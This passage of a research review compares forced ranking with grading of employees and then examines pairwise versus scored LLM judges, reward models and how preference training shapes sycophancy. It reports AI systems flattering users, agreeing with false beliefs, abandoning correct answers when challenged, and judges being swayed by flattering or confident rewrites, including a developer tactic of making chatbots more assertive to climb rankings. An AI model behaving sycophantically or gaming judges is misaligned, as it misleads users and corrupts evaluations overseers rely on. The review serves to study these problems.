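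The experiment is often relevant to arguments about ranking, but it doesn't compare ranking with grading. Both main groups competed on rank for a bonus, and only one also competed to stay. If a firm dismissed everybody below a fixed target, the remaining workers might be just as ungenerous. Ranks depended on the number of correct entries, so the participants also had no judge to please, and if they learned anything, it was to treat each other as rivals.

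### A firm with a cap on top ratings

Laboratory sessions last about two hours, but employees' ratings affect them for much longer. In *Cut to the Curve*, Bond (2025) followed 6,740 employees of a multinational pharmaceutical company through its 2016 appraisal and for 18 months afterwards. Bond also sat in on 18 of the meetings where managers and executives settled the ratings.

The company tried to limit its top two ratings, "Outstanding" and "Exceptional", to 20% of employees. It did not strictly enforce a quota at the bottom, and most other employees were rated "Solid". Managers nominated 26% of the workforce for a top rating, knowing that executives would have to reject some nominations. The executives lowered 251 of the 1,774 nominees to "Solid".

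Within 18 months, 16% of the downgraded employees had resigned, compared with 10% of the nominees who kept their top rating. In the simplest comparison, the downgraded were 34% more likely to leave at any given time. Bond also estimates that the risk doubled after adjusting for other differences, such as age and earlier ratings. Strictly, that estimate applies only to employees whose manager nominated nobody, and none of them could have been downgraded. For an employee whose manager nominated two people, the increase under the same model is about 40%.

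Larger bonuses did not keep the downgraded employees from leaving. They received about $40,500 on average, compared with $29,400 for those who kept their top rating, because managers shifted bonus money to them from the top-rated group as consolation. Managers also assured them that the rating did not reflect their performance or prospects. One vice-president in finance gave two employees the same bonus but could give only one a top rating. The other was furious and left within months.

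How the firm applied the cap matters for ingratiation. In the laboratory, the supervisor who watches the workers must also rank them. At this company, a manager with a team of about six could nominate as many people as she liked. Executives above her made most of the cuts, usually without her in the room. A human resources representative told Bond that managers "abdicate their responsibility to the system".

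Flattering a manager could therefore help an employee win a nomination but could not guarantee the rating. Human resources staff watched for favouritism in the meetings, and the executives tended to cut more from managers who had several nominees, so that most managers would keep at least one. Whether an employee kept a top rating therefore depended partly on how many colleagues her manager had also nominated.

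But the manager still wrote the first assessment, which the executives relied on, and still decided most of the bonus. The bonus ranges for "Solid" and the top ratings overlapped widely, so a manager who liked an employee could make up for a lost rating by adding several thousand dollars to the bonus. The cap reduced the manager's control over ratings but left her most of her control over bonuses, so an employee who wanted a larger bonus had as much reason as before to stay on good terms with her.

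Bond treats the downgraded employees as equal in merit to those who kept their ratings, since their managers nominated both and the two groups had similar ratings the year before. But managers had also given those earlier ratings, so if some nominees were favourites, executives may have been right to downgrade them. The same problem affects 1,360 other employees whom managers never nominated but who received large bonuses. Bond classes them as high performers and finds that they were also more likely to leave. Their bonuses show that their managers valued them, but this could be because they did good work or because their managers liked them.

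Everyone at the firm worked under the cap, so the study can't show whether employees would have flattered their managers more or less under free ratings. It shows that losing a scarce rating matters to people even when they lose no money, so comparing pay alone would understate what they might do to get one.

### Comparisons between firms

Other studies compare firms that rank with firms that don't. In *Forced Ranking Systems and Gender Gaps in Job Tenure*, Yan, Li and colleagues used career histories from online profiles. Women stayed in their jobs for less time than men on average, and the gap narrowed when firms abandoned forced ranking. Firms that drop forced ranking may change other policies at the same time, so the career data alone cannot isolate its effect. But in an experiment the researchers also ran, women under forced ranking were more likely than men to leave their roles, even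 when both were on an equal footing. A survey also found that more women than men resigned under such systems.

Pay follows a similar pattern. *Contemporary performance management practices and the gender pay gap* covers more than 23,000 employees in 150 organisations. Among professionals of the same rank, the gender pay gap was wider where employers used forced distribution and narrower where they used calibration committees, groups that review managers' ratings together.

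A slight bias that decides forced choices between near equals could explain the wider pay gap. But organisations choose their own appraisal systems, and those that choose forced distribution may differ in other ways, such as having a more competitive culture. Neither study shows whether men and women treated their supervisors differently.

The pharmaceutical company used calibration meetings together with a cap, so a firm can combine forced distribution with committees. A committee can correct one manager's favouritism by comparing her ratings with other managers' ratings, while a quota only limits how many favourites she can reward. In the pay data, committees and quotas had opposite effects. A firm that introduces both at once may credit the quota with an improvement that came from the committee.

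A workplace field study gives some support to the laboratory results on teamwork. Based on that study, Pull and Glökler (2020) warn companies that forced distribution might make employees less cooperative.

*Rank Incentives* (2012) reports that removing feedback about sales employees' rank increased their sales performance by 11%, and that only men's performance changed. Employees who ranked lower than they had expected shifted their effort to other tasks, such as selling different brands of furniture. The experiment varied what employees knew about their rank and involved no forced ratings, but its result contrasts with the card-sorting result, where competition made solo workers faster. An employee with several tasks can respond to a bad rank by putting her effort where she expects to look better, whereas someone sorting one pile of cards can only work faster or give up.

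A worker who chooses tasks because her supervisor sees them is engaging in influence activity. A forced distribution could push effort towards such tasks even if no one flatters a supervisor. Loberg and colleagues similarly predicted that workers would share less knowledge under a forced distribution, since a supervisor rarely sees one colleague helping another.

### The change in the US civil service

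The US government is now trying forced distribution on a much larger scale. A rule that took effect on 6 August 2026 lifted a ban on the practice for most federal civil servants. Supporters want to curb inflated ratings, and critics fear favouritism.

The experiment on creative tasks suggests that when work is hard to measure, as much government work is, supervisors who can give only a few top ratings may choose for the wrong reasons. The risk will depend largely on whether they make the final choice themselves or a committee reviews it.

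The change has no control group, so its effects will be hard to identify. A cap on top ratings automatically lowers the average rating, so a lower average will not show that supervisors have become more accurate. More complaints of favouritism would also be inconclusive, because people who lose a rating they used to get have a new reason to complain. An agency could learn more by introducing a cap in some offices before others and asking staff in both groups how much time they spend on work that only their supervisor will notice.

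## What judges notice and record when they compare and when they score

In the experiment on creative work, forced ratings depended more on eloquence than free ratings did. In a stricter test, the same supervisor would judge two versions of a finished piece that differ only in eloquence, with no memory of the other version. Researchers can't do this with a person, but they can with an AI judge. For example, they can add flattery to an answer without changing its facts, then have the same judge evaluate it both by comparing and by scoring.

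Seeing answers side by side may change what a judge notices, and so change k, the weight that influence carries relative to effort. Comparison also limits what the judge passes on, because the judge records which answer is better but not by how much.

### Flattery added to the losing answer

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on four judges, a small and a large model from each of the Llama and Qwen families. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six older chatbots. Each judge compared pairs of answers and also scored answers separately from 1 to 7. The researchers then had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer to be more flattering, more confident or wordier. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

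| Added to the losing answer | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |
| Confidence | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordiness | 35.2% | 9.3% |

The judge's size made no consistent difference. In comparisons, the larger Llama model flipped more often than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model flipped less often.

The flattering rewrites were exceptionally polite, accommodating and encouraging, but they did not endorse false claims. The test therefore covers a pleasing tone, not sycophancy in which a model repeats a user's mistake. A flip doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, because the researchers did not measure which answer was better, and a user may reasonably prefer a polite one. Some rewrites may also have been better written, since o3-mini is a stronger model than Alpaca-13B and the other old chatbots whose answers it edited. But both formats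 used the same rewrites, so better writing alone doesn't explain why comparing produced almost four times as many flips as scoring did.

In another of their tests, the right verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 answered prompts that each gave three formatting instructions. One prompt asked how to pay taxes and required exactly three paragraphs, certain keywords and some bullet points. The researchers used software to check that the answers followed all the instructions, then made versions with a more flattering, confident or wordy style. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, and both versions followed every instruction. Scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, and comparing in only 2% to 7%.

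The judges did not have to pick a winner, because the comparison prompt also let them declare a tie. Human judges seem more willing to choose a tie. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people comparing answers called 31% of pairs equal, although the answers in those pairs differed in quality.

Tripathi and colleagues also changed some answers so that they broke one, two or all three of the instructions. Judges could usually tell these from the correct answer, whether they were comparing or scoring. The researchers then gave the worse answers a confident tone. In comparisons, the two large judges became much worse at picking the correct answer, especially when the confident one broke only one or two instructions. Their scores remained about as accurate as before.

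A developer could exploit comparisons by making a chatbot's answers more assertive. When researchers did this to the three lowest-ranked chatbots, those chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons, but their positions changed less in one based on scores.

How a judge compares two answers can also depend on which other answers it sees. When two Llama 3 models ranked three answers to a prompt, replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. This can't happen when the judge scores each answer without seeing the others.

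### How much a coarse scale explains

Flattery may have little effect on scores only because a 7-point scale hides small changes in a judge's opinion, as free ratings did in the example with the three creative pieces. If flattery raises a judge's opinion of an answer from 5.8 to 6.1, the judge will give it a 6 both times but will choose the flattering version in a comparison.

A scale that hides small effects of flattery also hides small differences in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two answers directly. The scores tied in 59.8% of pairs and the comparisons in 3.9%. GPT-5 could often tell apart answers that it had scored the same. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied even though a reference rating favoured one answer. GPT-5's comparisons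 were right in about 78.5% of these pairs, and in about 94.1% of those where the reference rating showed a large gap.

Offering the judge more numbers may not help, since GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available. Developers can instead record the judge's uncertainty. A judge model assigns a probability to every possible score, and the usual method keeps only the likeliest. Suppose the probabilities for two answers are:

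- a 90% chance of a 6 and a 10% chance of a 7, which averages 6.1
- a 60% chance of a 6 and a 40% chance of a 7, which averages 6.4

Both answers receive a 6 when the judge records only its likeliest score, even if its average score for the second is 6.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main source of conflict between scores and comparisons. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that averages still help to identify the better answer when the likeliest scores tie. But if the second answer averages 6.4 only because it flatters the judge, recording the average lets flattery raise its score.

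Tripathi and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which should have left few exact ties. The high tie rate suggests that either the judges put nearly all the probability on one score or the researchers rounded the averages. It is therefore hard to say how much recording scores more finely would narrow the gap between 9% and 35%.

Coarseness probably doesn't explain all of it. In the test with broken instructions, the scale was fine enough for the judges to mark down a broken instruction, and a confident tone did not make up for it. If the judges had given tone and instructions the same relative weight when comparing, the broken instruction should usually have decided the comparison too, but tone often did. This suggests that comparing increased k, at least for confidence, the only trait the researchers tried in this test.

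Coarse scales also help explain why people's grades and comparisons conflicted so often in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Grading and comparing produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, and the other conflicts were between a tie in one format and a winner in the other. Different people did the grading and the comparing, so some of the opposite results may reflect personal taste.

Bansal and colleagues suspect that people also look for different things when they grade and when they compare, but their evidence is unclear. Their abstract reports that people gave denser answers higher grades, but in their worked example, people marked a dense answer down when grading and preferred it when comparing.

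More recent studies have tested other judges without adding flattery, so they can't show whether the gap that Tripathi and colleagues found persists. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each and score each answer 50 times. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges kept picking winners. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own most common verdict on the same pair. One judge also tended to favour whichever answer came first.

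The results of close comparisons therefore depend partly on chance and the order of the answers, as well as on any preference for flattery. A judge's scores for the same answer also vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that, across 12 judge models, at least one in five scores differed from the judge's own most frequent score for the same answer. As in the contest model, such noise in a ranking weakens the reward for good work as much as the reward for flattery.

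### When comparing is more accurate

Resisting flattery is of little use if the judge also overlooks good work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, following instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and other respects. For each task, a lawyer either graded three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs, but never both. The same group of lawyers used both methods.

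The comparisons favoured the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. The rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, not much better than the 50% from guessing. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment against 4.7 for the rubric. All eight AI models that the researchers tried as judges also did better when comparing.

The gap widened when the researchers pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task. The pooled comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while the pooled rubric scores had an average correlation of only 0.15. Independent errors tend to cancel out in a group, so many verdicts that are each right two times in three can add up to a nearly perfect ranking. Pooling doesn't remove errors that everybody shares, so having more lawyers use a rubric won't help if the rubric leaves out whatever makes the excellent answers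 better. On about three-quarters of the rubrics' criteria, answers of different quality earned the same points.

A shared taste doesn't cancel out either, and the lawyers may have shared a taste for long answers. The answer of higher intended quality was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers therefore had Claude write new versions of the weaker answers that were longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. The share of verdicts for the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. A simple model separates the effect of length (L) from the excellent answer's other advantages (Q):

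- before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. The model assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting changed nothing else. Preferring a longer memo is also not always a mistake, because it may cover points that a shorter one misses. The lawyers did not grade the lengthened answers with rubrics, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a rubric would have made padding less likely to influence them.

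Judges who compare two answers normally see them together and choose between them. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) separated seeing from choosing. AI judges graded how well answers in 47 language varieties matched what a native speaker would write, using a scale from 1 to 5 whether they saw one answer at a time or two. The researchers inferred from the grades which answer each judge preferred.

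All eight judges came closer to human preferences when shown both answers together. GPT-4.1 matched the human verdict on 59.2% of pairs when shown both and 41.7% when shown them separately. A judge can therefore grade answers and still benefit from having them side by side. However, the human raters had also seen both answers together, which may have favoured AI judges that did the same.

A detailed rubric raised agreement by 2.5 percentage points on average when judges saw one answer and by about 1 point when they saw two. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that a rubric and a second answer both give the judge something to measure against, so having one reduces the need for the other.

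Comparing also protects against one kind of manipulation. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found that adding fixed phrases to a text could inflate its absolute score much more easily than it could win comparisons.

### Joint and separate evaluation by people

Psychologists have studied the same difference in people, under the names joint and separate evaluation. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. When people saw only one, they offered more for the intact dictionary, $24 against $20. Most people can judge a dictionary's condition without seeing another, but they don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary.

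In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) found a similar effect when people assessed job candidates. Evaluators who saw candidates together relied more on each person's past performance, while those who saw one candidate at a time relied more on stereotypes about gender, an irrelevant trait.

Research on appraisals at work also gives ranking some support. In a 1986 meta-analysis, Heneman found that supervisors' ratings agreed only weakly with measured results such as sales, with a correlation of about 0.27. The agreement was stronger when supervisors rated workers relative to each other. One likely reason is that lenient supervisors give nearly everyone the same grade, which leaves little variation to correlate with results. But the finding comes from jobs with measurable results, where a worker's charm has the least influence on ratings.

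Hsee's explanation may account for the conflicting results with AI judges. A second item helps people judge traits that are hard to assess alone, such as the quality of a legal memo or how natural a text sounds. Whether an answer has three paragraphs is much easier to check, so the judges in the formatting test had little to learn about the criterion from a second answer. But seeing one may have made the difference in tone stand out. If so, comparing raises k for work that a judge can check alone and may lower it for work that she can't. Researchers could test this by adding the same flattery to both kinds of task.

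### What a win records

Once a judge has formed an opinion, the format determines how much of it reaches the model. Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers have the scores r_A and r_B, the chance that A wins is:

- P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training a reward model means working backward from the recorded wins to the scores that best fit them. For example, if the answer with a compliment wins 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, the compliment is worth about 0.4 points.

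Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one justification for the formula. Each answer has a true value, each judge adds a personal bias, and the answer with the higher total wins. The formula follows if the differences between these biases have a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. The scores therefore measure the gap between two answers relative to how much judges disagree.

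When nearly all judges agree, comparisons can fail to show how much an improvement matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two corrections, one of an obvious spelling mistake and one of dangerous medical advice. Almost every judge will prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so the win rates are about the same and the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two corrections equal value.

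A win rate shows how many judges prefer an answer, but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 90% of labellers slightly prefer answers with a warm opening, which makes the opening worth 2.2 points on a log-odds scale. Suppose also that 60% of labellers notice a certain factual error, and the others choose at random. Correcting the error then wins 80% of comparisons and is worth 1.4 points, however much harm the error could do.

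Developers often don't have win rates. Chatbot Arena can estimate them for whole models because it had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models by the time Sun and colleagues wrote. In data for training a reward model, a given answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the spelling fix and the medical correction each count as a single win. The reward model has to learn what winning answers have in common, and a warm tone may be easier to learn than accuracy because it looks much the same from one prompt to the next.

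### Why more comparisons do not help

Whitfill and Slocum prove that collecting more comparisons of this kind cannot solve the problem. According to their theorem, no method that learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better can always find the model that a developer would like best. The reason is easiest to see when two models differ on three prompts:

| Difference between the models | Better model | Value of the difference |
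|---|---|---|
| A avoids a dangerous medical error | A | 100 |
| B spells a word correctly | B | 0.2 |
| B has a more elegant style | B | 0.2 |

Model B wins two of three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 points overall, a difference that can't be determined from the wins alone.

The proof uses only two prompts and two developers. Model A gives the better answer to one prompt and model B to the other, and both developers agree on this. They disagree only about which prompt matters more, so one wants model A and the other wants model B. Their comparisons are identical, so any method will choose the same model for both and disappoint one of them. More comparisons would not help, because those would be identical too.

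The theorem holds even when judges are careful and unbiased. If no labeller favoured flattery, comparisons alone would still not show whether a better tone on two prompts outweighed a factual error on a third.

Ordinary grades lose less information than rankings do about how much answers differ in quality. On a scale from 1 to 7, a judge can give dangerous medical advice a 1 and a misspelt answer a 6. But Whitfill and Slocum note that the steps on such a scale have no fixed value, and a 5 is not five times as good as a 1. A judge also can't distinguish between two excellent answers that both get a 7.

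The missing margins matter less when a developer only wants to choose among several answers to one prompt. Sun and colleagues note that any scores that rank the answers correctly will do for this. Margins matter more in training, because one model has to serve all prompts and an improvement on some can make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum observed this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 examples kept out of training. The model's fit to the recorded preferences improved overall but ended up worse than at the start for 27% of these examples.

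### Recording how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. The labellers stated an amount but did not pay it. Some people name larger sums than others, so the researchers rescaled each labeller's amounts. The labellers reported that the extra question made each judgment take 6% to 10% longer.

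The amounts varied in sensible ways. One labeller put a rescaled value of 6.34 on replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures. In another pair, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" accurately, but one was slightly more formal and informative, and that difference was worth only 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum then compared ordinary DPO with a version that also uses the amounts. They first asked labellers directly which of two models they preferred, which was possible because the models differed on only three prompts. The version with amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83%. In a simulation, an existing reward model replaced the labellers and supplied exact margins. Training on the margins produced a 50% higher average reward than training on wins alone.

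In the most realistic experiment, the researchers trained a small chatbot on the human judgments. They then tested how often each version favoured the answer that people had preferred:

| Test | Wins only | Wins and amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

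Overall, the two versions did about equally well. The model trained only on wins did better on style, and the one trained on amounts did better on substance and on the pairs that labellers cared most about. This would be expected if a win for style counts as much as a win for accuracy. But the differences on substance are small, and another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the pairs into those that differed in substance and those that differed in style. The researchers did not measure flattery or unwarranted agreement, which are distinct from polished style, although labellers may reward them for similar reasons.

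The method still shows labellers two answers side by side, so if comparing answers makes tone stand out, it will do so here too. The method changes only what labellers record. The paired grades in *MENLO* also combine a side-by-side view with a recorded amount, as did the eight-point preference scale whose detail developers discarded before training. The formatting and MT-Bench tests did not include this combination. In an ordinary comparison, a labeller who picks a flattering answer gives it a full win. If she also has to name a price, she can value the compliment at five cents, though she could still value it at five dollars.

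## Pairwise preferences in training and the origin of sycophancy

Training with pairwise preferences can increase sycophancy, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than researchers often suggest. If labellers tend to pick the answer that agrees with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and training then makes the language model agree more. There is evidence for each of these steps. However, in three open models, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began, and preference training increased it in only four of nine tests.

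Most of this research examines only pairwise comparisons, so it can show whether they make a model more sycophantic, but not whether grades would have had a weaker effect. A few training experiments vary the feedback format, but they measure outcomes such as mathematical performance and image quality rather than sycophancy.

### The original evidence

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested five AI assistants from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants judged an argument more favourably when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its correct answers. When a user credited a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, Claude 2 praised Plath's imagery.

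Developers had trained all five assistants with human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in that feedback. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' preferences, and had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 traits, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each trait changed an answer's chance of being chosen.

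Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors that crowdworkers would prefer a response, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single trait changed the chance of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Crowdworkers were also more likely to prefer truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues also tracked Claude 2 during reinforcement learning and found that it gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as training went on. But the model was already sycophantic at the start, so they concluded that earlier training had probably contributed too. When they used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers, some kinds of sycophancy became rarer.

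In another test, they gave this reward model 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. It scored a persuasive defence of the misconception above a correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the corrections gave no reasons and the researchers had selected each defence from 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the defence higher 45% of the time.

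Crowdworkers also generally preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. Because they did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, their errors show that a persuasive answer can fool a judge, not that judges like being agreed with.

### How comparisons tilt the reward

When labellers prefer answers that agree with the user, training on their preferences makes a model more sycophantic only under certain conditions. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out these conditions for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts where the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct them.

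Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds that the answer is probably yes. Labellers may compare two answers that agree with the user, two that correct the user, or one of each. Comparing two agreeing answers can show which is better written, but not whether agreeing is better than correcting. The reward model can learn to favour agreement or correction only from pairs that contain one of each.

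To find the direction of the effect, Shapira and colleagues convert the win rate of each mixed pair into log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model measures differences between scores:

- log-odds = ln(agreeing answer's win rate / correcting answer's win rate)

They then average the log-odds over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labellers' choices, this average equals the mean reward for agreeing answers minus the mean reward for correcting ones. The tilt is towards agreement if this difference is positive and towards correction if it is negative.

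Suppose the agreeing answer about muscle wins 60% of mixed comparisons. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), so the gap is about 0.41. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely without letting the model drift too far from its starting point. If all agreeing answers have the same reward, and so do all correcting ones, the effect on the odds of agreeing is:

- new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap)

Here β measures how strongly the developer trains the model on the reward. If the model agreed in 30% of its answers before training, the results are:

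| Comparisons won by agreement | Reward gap | Agreement after weak training (β = 1) | Agreement after strong training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.41 | 39% | 76% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | −0.41 | 22% | 5% |

The same procedure therefore makes the model more sycophantic on one prompt and less sycophantic on another. When labellers favour correction, stronger training helps.

In general, an answer's reward depends on more than whether it agrees. Shapira and colleagues prove that weak training raises sycophancy if agreement and reward have a positive covariance, meaning that agreeing answers tend to get higher rewards than correcting ones. In the example, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.41, or about 0.085. This predicts a rise of 8.5 percentage points for β = 1, close to the actual rise of 9.

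The covariance also depends on how often the model agreed with the user before training. If it agreed 1% of the time, the same weak training would raise the rate to only 1.5%. Preference training can amplify a tendency the model already has, but it has little effect on a model that almost always corrects the user.

### When agreement wins but loses reward

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still earn less reward on average. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are obviously wrong and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of these comparisons. But their rewards relative to corrections, in log-odds, are +0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.60 for the obviously wrong ones. The weighted average is about −0.1, so weak training would make this model slightly less sycophantic.

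Predicting what training will do therefore requires knowing how strongly labellers prefer one response over another, as well as how often they prefer agreement. A few comparisons in which nearly all labellers reject the response that agrees with the user can outweigh many in which a slim majority prefers it.

Strong training can also reverse the effect of weak training, because it favours the answers with the highest rewards, even if answers of that kind earn less on average. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections earn 0 and the other 5% earn 4. Agreeing answers earn more on average, so weak training (β = 0.5) raises their share from 30% to 35%. Strong training (β = 2) favours the few excellent corrections so heavily that the share falls to 2%. If a few agreeing answers have exceptionally high rewards instead, weak training can reduce agreement and strong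 training can increase it.

These results assume unlimited comparisons and a model that training can adjust perfectly. If labellers' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds can point in the wrong direction.

The only part of the theory specific to ranking is how comparisons produce a reward gap, through the average log-odds. The gap affects the model in the same way wherever it comes from. If judges graded answers separately and gave agreeing ones 0.41 points more on average, a reward model that predicted those grades would have the same gap, and training on that reward model at the same strength would raise agreement by as much. Ranking would do more harm only if it produced a larger gap, or if developers trained more strongly on the resulting rewards.

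### How often real reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the tilt toward agreeing with users in three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. Their prompts were factual questions that included a user's mistaken guess or unfounded objection. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then compared the average rewards.

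The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but gave agreement the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40%. This share was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) as the smallest.

When the researchers selected answers by reward, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement received more reward and fell on the others, as the direction of the tilt predicted. A model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. This overall increase is consistent with the theory even if most prompts tilt towards correction, because large reward gaps on a minority of prompts can outweigh small gaps on the rest.

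The 30% to 40% figure is approximate because the instructions probably changed more than agreement. The researchers told the model to support the user in one case and to put factual accuracy first in the other, so the agreeing answers may also have sounded more encouraging. They did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also had no mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

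### What labellers chose in three data sets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether people prefer agreeable answers, using human choices from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They graded each answer's agreeability from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement), then checked whether the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative.

| Data set | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
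|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

In all three data sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, which narrows the gaps. Without these pairs, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Two other AI graders found gaps in the same direction, and the gap was again smallest in Community Alignment.

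A preference for agreeable answers can be reasonable, because many users are right. The gaps for different kinds of claim are more informative:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

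In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. In Chatbot Arena, this preference was strongest for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most to excuse bad behaviour. Labellers for Community Alignment slightly preferred the answer that agreed less with such claims.

All three data sets record comparisons, so comparisons alone cannot explain why their labellers reacted so differently. The judge's role may matter more. Chatbot Arena's voters were judging answers to their own prompts, and people like being told they were right in an argument. Community Alignment was designed to study values, so its annotators may have thought more about them. But the prompts and answers also differ, so comparing the data sets cannot isolate the effect of the judge's role.

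Labellers who reward agreement only when it is deserved could still produce a sycophantic model. If most claims in a data set are valid, labellers will often rightly prefer answers that agree with them. The reward model may then learn to favour agreement in general, even with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train reward models on the three data sets to test it.

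### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should show little of it beforehand. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small models, using versions their developers had published after pretraining on general text, after fine-tuning on example answers and after preference training.

They used three published tests of sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. The Perez test measures how often a model sides with a user's opinion on philosophy, politics or language research, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice and similar prompts to measure how often a model validates users' feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts users' assumptions.

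| Test and model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Perez, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Perez, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Perez, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
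| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
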